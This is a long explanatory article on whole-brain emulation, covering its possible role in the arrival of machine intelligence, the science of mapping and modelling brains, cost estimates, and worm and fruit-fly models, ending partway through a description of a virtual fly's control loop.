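# Will whole-brain emulation be central to the transition to machine intelligence?

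## The routes to machine intelligence and what "central" means

Whole-brain emulation, popularly called mind uploading, is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the copy works as the original did. Nobody has yet done this for any animal, not even the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose roughly 300 neurons biologists mapped in the 1980s. Futurists and some AI researchers have long discussed emulation as a main way machines might reach human-level intelligence. The transition to machine intelligence is the period in which machines come to do most of the thinking that humans now do. Whether emulation will be central to that transition depends on how neuroscience and AI develop, and on what "central" means. People who argue about emulation often mean different things by it.

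The classic reason to care which route comes first is economic. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that designing a mind from scratch would prove so hard that scientists learned to copy brains first. The first human-level workers on computers would then be people, with human motives and memories, and anyone could duplicate them along with their training. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who agrees to a new copy whenever that copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. She keeps agreeing until contract lawyers' wages fall to that minimum, and by then a large fraction of contract lawyers are copies of her. Engineered AI is machine intelligence that people build by design and training, without copying any individual brain. If it arrives first, the new workers will be products. Hanson thought that people who owned loyal human-level AIs would have hardly any reason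 to work except pleasure.

The other reason for pursuing emulation is safety. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, lists among the motives the hope that AI with an architecture like the brain's would be easier to align with human values. Maximilian Schons, who led the survey, took up the subject mainly for this reason, but reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) being less certain of it now because AI has advanced so quickly.

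### Four routes

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes emulation as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan and running the model on suitable hardware. An emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. An upload is an emulation of a particular person or animal, presented as that individual running on a computer. Emulation is appealing largely because it would require little understanding of how the brain as a whole works. Hanson compares it to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program achieves its results, provided the programmer knows the language it is written in. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small parts such as cells and synapses, the junctions between neurons.

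Most of today's AI takes a different route, based on language. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of human text, typically by having it predict what comes next, and then refine it with further training. The model learns from what millions of people have written, without any brain scanning. Schons compares such models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than a bird's feathers and muscles. A language model can finish a sentence as a person would, but it uses a different process to do so.

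Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, is engineered AI that borrows general principles from neuroscience. According to the online notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treats the difference between this and emulation as a matter of degree. Copying a brain very closely gives an emulation, while borrowing a few key insights gives an AI that might be very unlike a human. Even hostile critics of emulation tend to accept such borrowing. Tyler, in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, calls scanning whole brains a "ridiculous joke" but does not object to looking to the brain for clues. Brain-inspired AI also overlaps with the language-based route, since language models run on artificial neural networks, whose units began as crude models of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful in pattern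 recognition and AI, so an emulation project could also improve AI that does not copy any individual's brain.

Personality capture uses a person's writings, recordings and answers to questionnaires to build a model that responds as the person would, without examining the brain. If it is a language model that the person corrects while alive, it is called a sideload. Qiyao (Catherine) Liang, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, uses the phrase "digital descendant" for a model that imitates someone's memories, personality and behaviour, and mentions whole-brain emulation as a further possibility. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses a more ambitious version called "reconstructive uploading", in which a superintelligent AI uses video, writings, genetic material and the testimony of friends to reconstruct something close to the original mind. Chalmers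 also allows brain scans among the records, so reconstructive uploading is a wider category than personality capture as defined here.

Personality capture cannot be how machines first gain general ability, because a sideload gets that ability from a language model and uses records only to supply the particular person. It belongs in the comparison because it is an alternative to emulation as a way to preserve someone. Bostrom's list of routes also includes improving biological brains, connecting them to computers and organising people into better networks, but those raise the abilities of living humans and do not produce a separate machine intelligence.

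### Emulation and simulation

An upload and a sideload might both answer a letter just as the original person would, but they would produce the answer in different ways. Sandberg and Bostrom use two terms from computing to describe this difference. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them.

Software that runs old console games is an emulator in this sense. It reproduces the console's processor and memory, and how each instruction changes them, so a game that the emulator's author never saw will still run, often with its original bugs. It does not reproduce the voltages in the console's chips, because the games do not depend on them. This is why the definition of emulation includes a chosen level of detail. A weather model is closer to a simulation. Forecasters need it to predict tomorrow's rain roughly correctly,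 and they use an averaged formula for clouds too small for the model's grid. Weather models still contain a good deal of real physics, so the two examples are towards opposite ends of a range.

Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal version. A system has a state *x*(*t*) that changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* once the states have been relabelled one for one, so that it reaches those outputs by the same steps. A simulation that isn't an emulation may still produce the right outputs through an ingenious choice of *G*.

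The definition, applied strictly, would rule out emulating brains, because two copies of a chaotic system drift apart after the smallest initial difference, and even three neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore use a looser standard. Since the brain is noisy, an emulation may depart from the original as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise. If an upload orders tea when its original would have ordered coffee, that difference alone doesn't make the emulation a failure.

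Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns to reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas a true emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. They explain that a diary contains far less information than it would take to fix the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. This is a thought experiment, not a test, and a diary records only a little about a person. Thousands of hours of recordings would narrow the range of possible brains considerably, but it is hard to see how they could supply a memory that the person never voiced and that never affected anything they did.

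The same survey sets out a scale from pure simulation to full emulation, with separate ratings for features such as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the ability of connections to change with experience. It also sets a minimum that a model must reach to count as an emulation, and it counts a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A model can be built in the right way to count as an emulation and still be inaccurate.

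For many purposes, such as drafting a contract, the distinction makes no difference because the employer cares about the result. It matters more when the copy has to handle situations that no record covers, and most of all when it was made to preserve a particular person.

### What "central" could mean

The differences between those purposes matter once someone claims that emulation will be central. There is no agreed list of what the claim might mean, so the four meanings below are a working division.

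It may be a claim about **arrival**, that emulation will be the first way a machine reaches human-level ability. Tyler attacks this version, in which engineers scan a brain and run it on a computer before other kinds of intelligent machine become workable. Experts were once sharply split on a similar question. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller that asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing more than one answer. Emulation got 0% among the hundred most-cited authors in AI and 46% among people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence. The survey predates today's language models, and it asked which approaches might contribute most rather than which would come first, so a respondent who chose emulation might have expected brain research only to supply ideas.

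A different claim, about **labour**, is that emulations will do most of the work that machines do. Emulation could arrive first and still do little of that work, if engineered AI followed a few years later at a thousandth of the price. It could also arrive second but be cheap enough to do most of it. Much of the fiction about uploading is about labour. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin (2026) describes the television series *Pantheon*, in which companies exploit uploaded people as cheap office workers, and observes that AI already matches or beats the fictional uploads at many of the tasks in such stories, including writing reports, developing software and translating. Belkin concludes that there will probably never be economic demand for the abilities of simulated human brains. The observation is strong evidence about the present, but a conclusion about all future demand also depends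 on what emulations would cost to run and whether any job strictly requires a human mind.

Emulation might instead be central to **safety**, by determining whether the transition goes well. A few dozen emulations of trusted people, supervising AI systems at a critical moment, could matter more than a billion ordinary workers. Emulation could also make the transition more dangerous, if research on it helped advance engineered AI before anyone knew how to control it. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a detailed assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, djbinder considers separately when emulation could arrive and whether it would matter if it did. djbinder concludes that emulation will probably come after human-level AI and that the case that it would make the transition safer is weak, but deliberately leaves out what emulations might do in the longer term.

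That omission leaves room for a claim about **continuation**, that emulation is how human individuals carry on after the transition. Some people are already acting on the idea. According to Costandi (2026), in *Afterlife*, Sam Altman, who now runs the company behind ChatGPT, paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join the waiting list of a start-up called Nectome. He told a reporter at the time that he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud. Nectome hopes to preserve brains within minutes of death so that someone can digitise them later, but it still does not offer the service.

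Altman's two bets are consistent, because emulation could play no part in the arrival of machine intelligence and still allow a person to continue. In a sequence Chalmers describes, a person dies and technicians preserve the brain at low temperature. Engineered AI then reaches human level and improves itself far beyond it, with no help from emulation. The technology that follows is good enough to read the preserved brain and run it, and this person is around to see the result only because of emulation. The opposite could also happen. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, which would make them generic rather than copies of anyone in particular. Strictly, such a model is not an emulation as defined above, because it reproduces no particular brain. It might still do a great deal of work, but nobody would have survived as it.

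Most philosophical writing about uploading concentrates on consciousness and personal identity, which bear mainly on continuation. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria treat these issues separately. An emulation might fill a social role, for instance by performing all the tasks of a normal human job, it might have the kind of conscious experiences the original brain would have had, or it might continue the original person. They hold that success up to and including the social role requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. Hanson had made much the same point, arguing that some people will doubt that an upload feels anything, but that it must act as if it does because it acts like the original brain. An upload without conscious experience could still do legal work and lower lawyers' wages.

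For someone hoping to live on as an upload, the question that matters is whether they would survive the process. Chalmers divides this into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, and a yes to one does not settle the other. He thinks a good enough copy would be conscious because consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. In his view, simulating consciousness would produce real consciousness, just as simulating a computer produces a real computer, whereas simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet. But a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person would be conscious in the same way as the original and still be someone else.

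These issues also affect the other meanings of "central" to some extent. Hanson worried that pirates might steal an upload and secretly force millions of illicit copies to work. This would be large-scale theft if the copies feel nothing and slavery if they are conscious, but counting the work they do would not distinguish the two cases.

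## How a brain would be emulated and what that requires

Laboratories can already do some version of every step of brain emulation on small brains or pieces of larger ones. For a complete emulation, researchers would record a brain's activity during life, preserve and slice the brain after death, image the slices and trace every neuron through the images. They would then work out how each connection behaves, run the result as a program and connect the program to a physical or simulated body. Slicing destroys the brain, so nobody can check afterwards how a particular neuron fired.

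### Recording a living brain

Modellers need recordings of brain activity so that they can adjust a model's parameters until it reproduces part of that activity, then test the model against the part they held back.

Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. Calcium imaging records the most neurons at once. Researchers genetically engineer neurons to glow when they fire, then film the glow through a microscope. In mice, this can follow about a million neurons near the brain's surface, but at only two frames a second, so it misses individual spikes. Electrodes record each spike, but from a few thousand neurons at most. Voltage imaging, which uses molecules that respond directly to a neuron's voltage, may eventually record individual spikes across as many neurons as calcium imaging does. It has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish,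 but the signals are dim and need strong light that damages cells, so sessions usually last only minutes.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008. The most complete simultaneous recordings at single-cell resolution cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Mice are harder to record because light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. In humans, researchers have to use electrodes, often during brain surgery, and one study recorded up to about 100 of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes. Complete recordings of a human brain at single-cell resolution look permanently out of reach, so a human emulation would have to take most of its information from dead tissue.

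Recording neurons' activity is also not enough to show which ones drive which. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons sensitive to light, so an experimenter can switch them on and see what follows. Randi and colleagues did this for 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The signals often did not follow the wiring diagram, because some neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses. These chemicals are hard to track because researchers have reliable sensors for about 12 to 15 of them, while studies have found between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain, many of them signalling molecules.

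### From tissue to wiring diagram

As the animal dies, technicians preserve its brain by flushing it with chemicals that fix its structure. They remove the brain and cut it into slabs about a millimetre thick. For electron microscopy, they cut each slab into sections typically 30 to 100 nanometres thick, about a thousandth of the width of a human hair. This works well on small samples, but clean slabs are harder to cut from bigger brains, and every damaged section makes it harder to follow the fibres that crossed it.

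The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are about 50 nanometres wide. Tracing them requires images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres across. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, so nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams in parallel and capture up to about 200 million voxels a second after allowing for downtime. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels of 10 nanometres, so twenty such machines would need about four years, running day and night. The images would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

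A human brain is more than 2,000 times larger than a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of it would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with roughly 16 zettabytes of digital storage in the whole world in 2025. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, several times what a large data centre holds. The microscopes are a bigger obstacle, since imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 of them and an advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

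Expansion microscopy might make electron microscopes unnecessary. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water so that it swells in every direction. At 16-fold expansion, a 50-nanometre axon becomes 800 nanometres wide, large enough to see with a light microscope. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this method to reconstruct a small piece of mouse cortex about as accurately as the best electron microscopy. They could also label particular proteins and so tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones, information that electron microscope images largely lack. It took six and a half hours to cover 0.001 cubic millimetres, and at that rate one microscope would need about 370 years for a mouse brain. Faster optics should help a good deal, because the swelling does not limit the speed, but nobody has tried to expand anything close to the size of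 a human brain.

Once the images exist, software has to follow each neuron from one image to the next. An axon a millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections, each 20 nanometres thick, and a mistake in any of them can split the neuron in two or join it to a neighbour. People then correct the result, which is called proofreading. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. As a result, the large mammalian samples remain mostly uncorrected. The MICrONS consortium imaged a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of the axons. In a human sample of similar size, they had finished 104 of about 16,000 cells.

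Automated tracing is improving quickly. PATHFINDER, which Google released in 2025, generates many ways of joining fragments and uses a neural network to pick out the results that look like real neurons. On high-quality electron microscope images, it let a proofreader get through 84 times as much tissue. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 marker proteins, so that each neuron makes its own combination and software can match two fragments by colour even across a gap. In mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than with single-colour labelling. But the viruses have to get into nearly every neuron, and an advanced carrier injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

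These methods have produced complete maps of the fly nervous system but not of any mammal's. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers all the neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly, about 166,000 cells. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as joint work by Janelia, Google and others. New mouse maps are coarser. *最详细小鼠大脑运动皮层图谱绘成* (刘, 2026) reports an atlas that draws on 547 experiments to divide the mouse motor cortex into 16 areas according to where each sends its signals. The atlas shows which regions connect, but not individual synapses. The largest synapse-level projects now under way aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

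### Why the wiring does not yet reveal the function

A complete, error-free map of a brain's wiring might show that one neuron touches another at twelve synapses, but not how much the second neuron's voltage changes when the first one fires. That change depends on which transmitter the first releases, which receptors the second has, and how many ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the membrane) are open nearby. A synapse's size is a partial clue to its strength. Holler and colleagues recorded from connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that bigger synapses were reliably stronger.

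Recordings of activity can fill in some of the rest, but very different settings can produce the same activity. A circuit with strong excitation and strong inhibition may fire at the same rate as one where both are weak, yet the two could respond quite differently to a drug or an unfamiliar situation. In a 2014 interview with the AI-safety institute MIRI, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, the neuroscientist objected that early planning for emulation had neglected this problem. He said the roadmap, which he dates to 2007, dealt almost entirely with collecting data on structure and did not explain how to identify what an unknown system does. In his view, nobody can settle how much detail an emulation needs without solving that problem.

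Zanichelli and colleagues favour using small animals to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its behaviour, then applying the results to large animals. In a worm or a larval zebrafish, researchers can hope to measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual. They could then train a model to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure, and use that model on mammalian brains, where only the structure is available. The plan is sensible, but nobody knows whether a rule learned from fish neurons will hold for human ones. Researchers could test it in a mammal using samples such as the MICrONS cubic millimetre, which has data on both activity and wiring.

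Gwern's *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads* addresses a related problem, that brain data rarely come from a single animal. Single-neuron recordings might come from one mouse, scalp recordings from a second and connectome slices from a third. It proposes training a neural network to stand in for each brain region, then linking the networks and adjusting them until together they reproduce whole-brain measurements. Researchers could swap in more realistic models region by region as scans became available, and uploading a particular person might require scanning only the regions where people differ most. This is still only a proposal, and such a model would begin as a simulation and become an emulation only as real wiring replaced the learned parts.

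### The model neuron

To run a brain model, programmers replace each neuron with equations. One of the simplest choices is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which treats the cell membrane as a store of charge with a slow leak. Its voltage *V* follows the equation

τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*_rest) + *R* *I*(*t*)

where *V*_rest is the resting voltage, *I*(*t*) is the incoming current, *R* is the membrane's resistance and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets *V*.

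For example, a neuron might rest and reset at −70 millivolts, fire at −50 and have τ = 20 milliseconds. A steady current with *RI* = 15 millivolts raises the voltage towards −55, which is below the threshold, so the neuron never fires. With *RI* = 25 millivolts, the voltage rises towards −45 and crosses the threshold after 20 × ln(25/5), or about 32 milliseconds. The neuron then resets and the cycle repeats, producing about 31 spikes a second.

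In a network, most of the current into a neuron comes from other neurons. For neuron *i* it is *I*ᵢ(*t*) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*), where *s*ⱼ is a brief pulse after each spike of neuron *j* and *w*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection, negative if it inhibits. A connectome shows which of the *w*s are not zero, but researchers cannot yet determine their values from the structure.

This model needs only about 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond because it leaves out so much. It has no branches, although a real neuron's branches do some processing of their own. It has no neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole populations of neurons respond. To include them, a modeller would have to let thresholds and connection strengths shift across large parts of the network at once. The model lacks plasticity, the ability of connections to change with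 experience, so the *w*s stay fixed and an upload could form no lasting memory of anything that happened after the scan. It also omits glia, the non-neuronal cells that help regulate the chemistry around neurons.

Modellers can add much of this. The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the main ion channels separately and requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond. Dividing a neuron into several compartments, each modelled this way, captures some of the processing in its branches. A common rule for plasticity strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Nobody knows which additions a faithful emulation needs.

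### Levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom dealt with that uncertainty by listing eleven levels of detail, from a few large functional modules down to quantum mechanics. The table groups these levels. The three single figures come from their roadmap, as quoted by AI Impacts (2015), and the outer limits come from the range given by Zanichelli and colleagues. FLOPS are arithmetic operations per second.

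| Level in the 2008 roadmap | What the model represents | FLOPS for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: modules, regions, populations | Large functional units or average activity of groups of neurons | from about 10¹⁵ |
| 4: spiking neural network | Individual neurons, their spikes and their connections | 10¹⁸ |
| 5: electrophysiology | Ion channels and currents in the parts of each neuron | 10²² |
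| 6: metabolome | The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 7–9: proteins and their complexes | Protein levels, states and locations | up to about 10³⁰ |
| 10–11: single molecules, quantum | Individual molecular events | higher still |

El Capitan, the top-ranked supercomputer in 2024, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, in theory enough to run a spiking network the size of a human brain. Emulating the brain's electrophysiology would take nearly 6,000 such machines, and emulating its metabolome would take almost 6 million. Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected emulation to require electrophysiology or slightly finer detail, but they based this on judgement rather than measurements.

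Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that the coarser levels would capture everything people want from an emulation. He argues that beliefs plausibly depend on the role they play in thinking and acting, which a copy of the wiring might preserve, but that experiences such as seeing green may depend on finer neurochemical details. If they do, an emulation detailed enough to work as a lawyer could still be too coarse for someone who hopes to live on as an emulation.

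### Memory and communication

Arithmetic is no longer the main constraint on a mouse-sized model at the spiking level. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of each mouse neuron needs between 0.3 and 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 70 million neurons, the total is around 10¹⁴ operations a second and 1 to 2 terabytes. A single top-end AI chip can do the arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so it takes four to eight chips to hold the model. Schons assumes much more arithmetic per neuron and estimates about 20 chips, which is still a small cluster.

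When the model is spread over many chips, neurons on one chip have to keep sending spikes to neurons on the others. Most simulators update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second, and the chips can spend much of their time waiting for each other's messages. In 2024 Lu and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, and it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons attributes this slowness more to communication between the chips than to their computing power. A real emulation would be harder, since Lu and colleagues estimated the connections from coarse brain imaging and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

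Hardware trends make this worse. Roughly every two years, peak arithmetic speed has tripled, while the speed of reading memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. Over a decade, those rates compound to about 240-fold for arithmetic, 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for links.

Software could recover some of the loss by computing only when a spike arrives. Human cortical neurons often average only a few spikes a second at rest, so most of the 10,000 updates change very little. Skipping them could reduce the computation by a few orders of magnitude. The savings shrink in busy, densely connected networks, and the method works poorly for detailed neuron models because their channels change continuously.

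### Giving the model a body

A brain without input soon stops behaving normally, so an emulation needs sensory input and a body to move. Software has to convert light, sound and touch into activity in the right sensory neurons, and convert motor neuron activity into movement. Physics software developed for robotics can already simulate muscles, limbs and contact with the ground, and some models of small animals use it. Hormones and other signals carried in the blood are harder to include, and most models omit them.

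It is less clear whether the body has to resemble the original. A violinist has learned to play with arms of a particular length and weight, and hormones affect mood and drive, so a generic body might leave an upload clumsy or changed in temperament. But people lose limbs or receive artificial hearts without becoming someone else. Mandelbaum considers the body a small obstacle compared with copying the brain, and that seems right for ordinary work, provided the emulation can learn to use its new body.

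A body also makes a stricter test possible. One benchmark gives a model 10 seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. A model could do well at that by picking up statistical patterns. A model with the wrong mechanism would find it harder to steer a simulated fish through an unfamiliar tank, or to respond correctly when an experimenter silences a group of neurons.

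### What a connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the first worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron, adjusted for inflation, and that of recent larval zebrafish work at about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Doing it for $1 billion would require the price to fall about 8,600-fold, to about one cent per neuron. Mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion at the zebrafish price, and doing it for $1 billion would require a price of about $14 per neuron.

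With today's methods, the human figure is probably too low. A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons in at most 0.08 cubic millimetres of brain, or 800 cubic micrometres per neuron. The human average is about 14,000, so each neuron requires imaging some 17 times as much tissue. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 for a rodent neuron. The Allen Institute's *out of the blue* describes the longest brain cell yet measured in a mouse, and some human axons run from the motor cortex to the lower spine. However, about 69 billion of the 86 billion human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells that should be much easier to trace than the cortical neurons on which the $1,000 estimate is based.

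If software does nearly all the proofreading, Schons expects a first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and a first human one about $100 billion, or just over a dollar per neuron. The human figure is the mouse figure multiplied by about a thousand. Both estimates depend heavily on automation. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report put imaging a mouse brain at $200–300 million and proofreading it by hand at $7–21 billion.

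That money would pay for a map of one brain's wiring, but not for a record of its activity. A project that recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

The field is small for the scale of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. The main American programme for mapping brain connections began in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years, but changes in government funding priorities appear to have affected one of the largest projects in early 2025. Zanichelli's team recommends specialised companies and non-profit research organisations with reliable long-term funding, because an ordinary university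 laboratory would struggle to keep dozens of microscopes running for years.

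## What the worm and fruit-fly models show

Small animals are the best way to find out how much of a brain a model has to copy, because researchers can check the model's predictions on living animals with nearly the same neurons. No model of a worm or a fly yet does more than a few of the things the animal does. But fruit-fly models have predicted a good deal about simple reflexes from wiring alone. In March 2026 a San Francisco start-up, Eon Systems, connected one of these models to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly.

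### Why nobody has emulated the worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons by the usual count. White and colleagues spent 15 years tracing them by hand on printed electron micrographs, and in 1986 they published a map of about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between neurons. An ordinary home computer can run a network of that size. Zanichelli and colleagues explain in their history of worm models that the main obstacle to modelling the worm has been missing data.

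Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes. To measure these voltages precisely, experimenters have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still and record from one or a few cells at a time. Modellers therefore lack basic electrical measurements for large parts of the nervous system. They also leave out the worm's neuropeptides, more than 300 signalling molecules that probably account for many of the signals that Randi and colleagues found did not match the wiring diagram.

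White's team also made the 1986 map by combining material from three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and a male. Later maps of individual worms showed that 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ even between hermaphrodites of the same age, so activity recorded in one worm does not exactly fit the wiring of another. The recordings are also short. Atanas and colleagues filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, following about 150 neurons in the head at fewer than two frames a second.

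OpenWorm, an open-science project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls. In the version its developers described in 2018, signals ran from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm could not react to its surroundings. In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, signals run in both directions. It models 136 neurons, less than half of the worm's total, in fine detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The team checked five of the modelled neurons against electrode recordings, then adjusted the connections until the whole network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. That match does not guarantee that the model's connection strengths are the same as a real worm's.

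Simeon and colleagues instead ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Extending that to about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

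Part of the problem is that the many laboratories studying the worm collect data for their own purposes and in different formats, and none has all the skills that a full model needs. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in turn and measuring how the others respond, which they expect to take thousands of hours of experiments. Until someone does this, the lack of a full model is weak evidence that emulation is impossible, though it is much better evidence that a wiring map is not enough.

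### What a simple model gets from the fly's wiring

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the first version took 33 person-years of proofreading.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this wiring into a working model with few additions. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation with the same settings. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, the model's only free parameter. Each neuron excites or inhibits others according to its transmitter, which software predicts. A neuron rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. With the model's time constants, one spike arriving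 through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so a resting neuron fires only if about 160 synapses deliver a spike together, or fewer deliver several in quick succession.

Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and followed the activity through the brain to MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. MN9 fired in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. This is good evidence that the real pattern of connections carries the signal.

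The model also predicted that a little-studied group of taste neurons would suppress feeding unless the sugar signal was strong. Biologists had not known this, and earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. When the team used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, the flies became less willing to extend the proboscis towards a weak sugar solution but still extended it towards a strong one.

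Some of the model's failures have likely causes. Every model neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. In a real fly, inhibiting an inhibitory neuron can free another neuron to fire, and the model missed a cell type that probably triggers feeding in this way. Its prediction was also wrong for a cell type that seems to rely on neuropeptides. The model also doesn't represent hunger or any other internal state. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use, the model is well towards emulation for wiring, but at the "pure simulation" end for plasticity and neuromodulation, because it includes neither.

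The map also leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where roughly 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into leg movements. Two teams published maps of both the brain and the cord in 2026. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced Janelia and Google's 166,000-neuron map of the male fly in September. The other map, of a female, appeared in *Nature* in June, and its makers also identified which muscles and organs the neurons serve. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes their main finding, that sensory neurons mostly influence the motor neurons of the same body part, while central brain regions have only weak effects. The researchers estimated these influences by simulating how signals would travel through the wiring, so they still need to test them in living flies.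 If they are right, a model of the brain alone lacks most of what directly drives a fly's movements.

Within days, hobbyists were training the male map to play the video games *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault looked at the demonstrations with available source code and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome or adjusted the connections themselves, so the fly's wiring may contribute very little to the results.

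### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026, in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the company's virtual fly "a real uploaded animal". In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to groom off virtual dust, walks on and eats. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained that the team had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

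The program repeats a loop of four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
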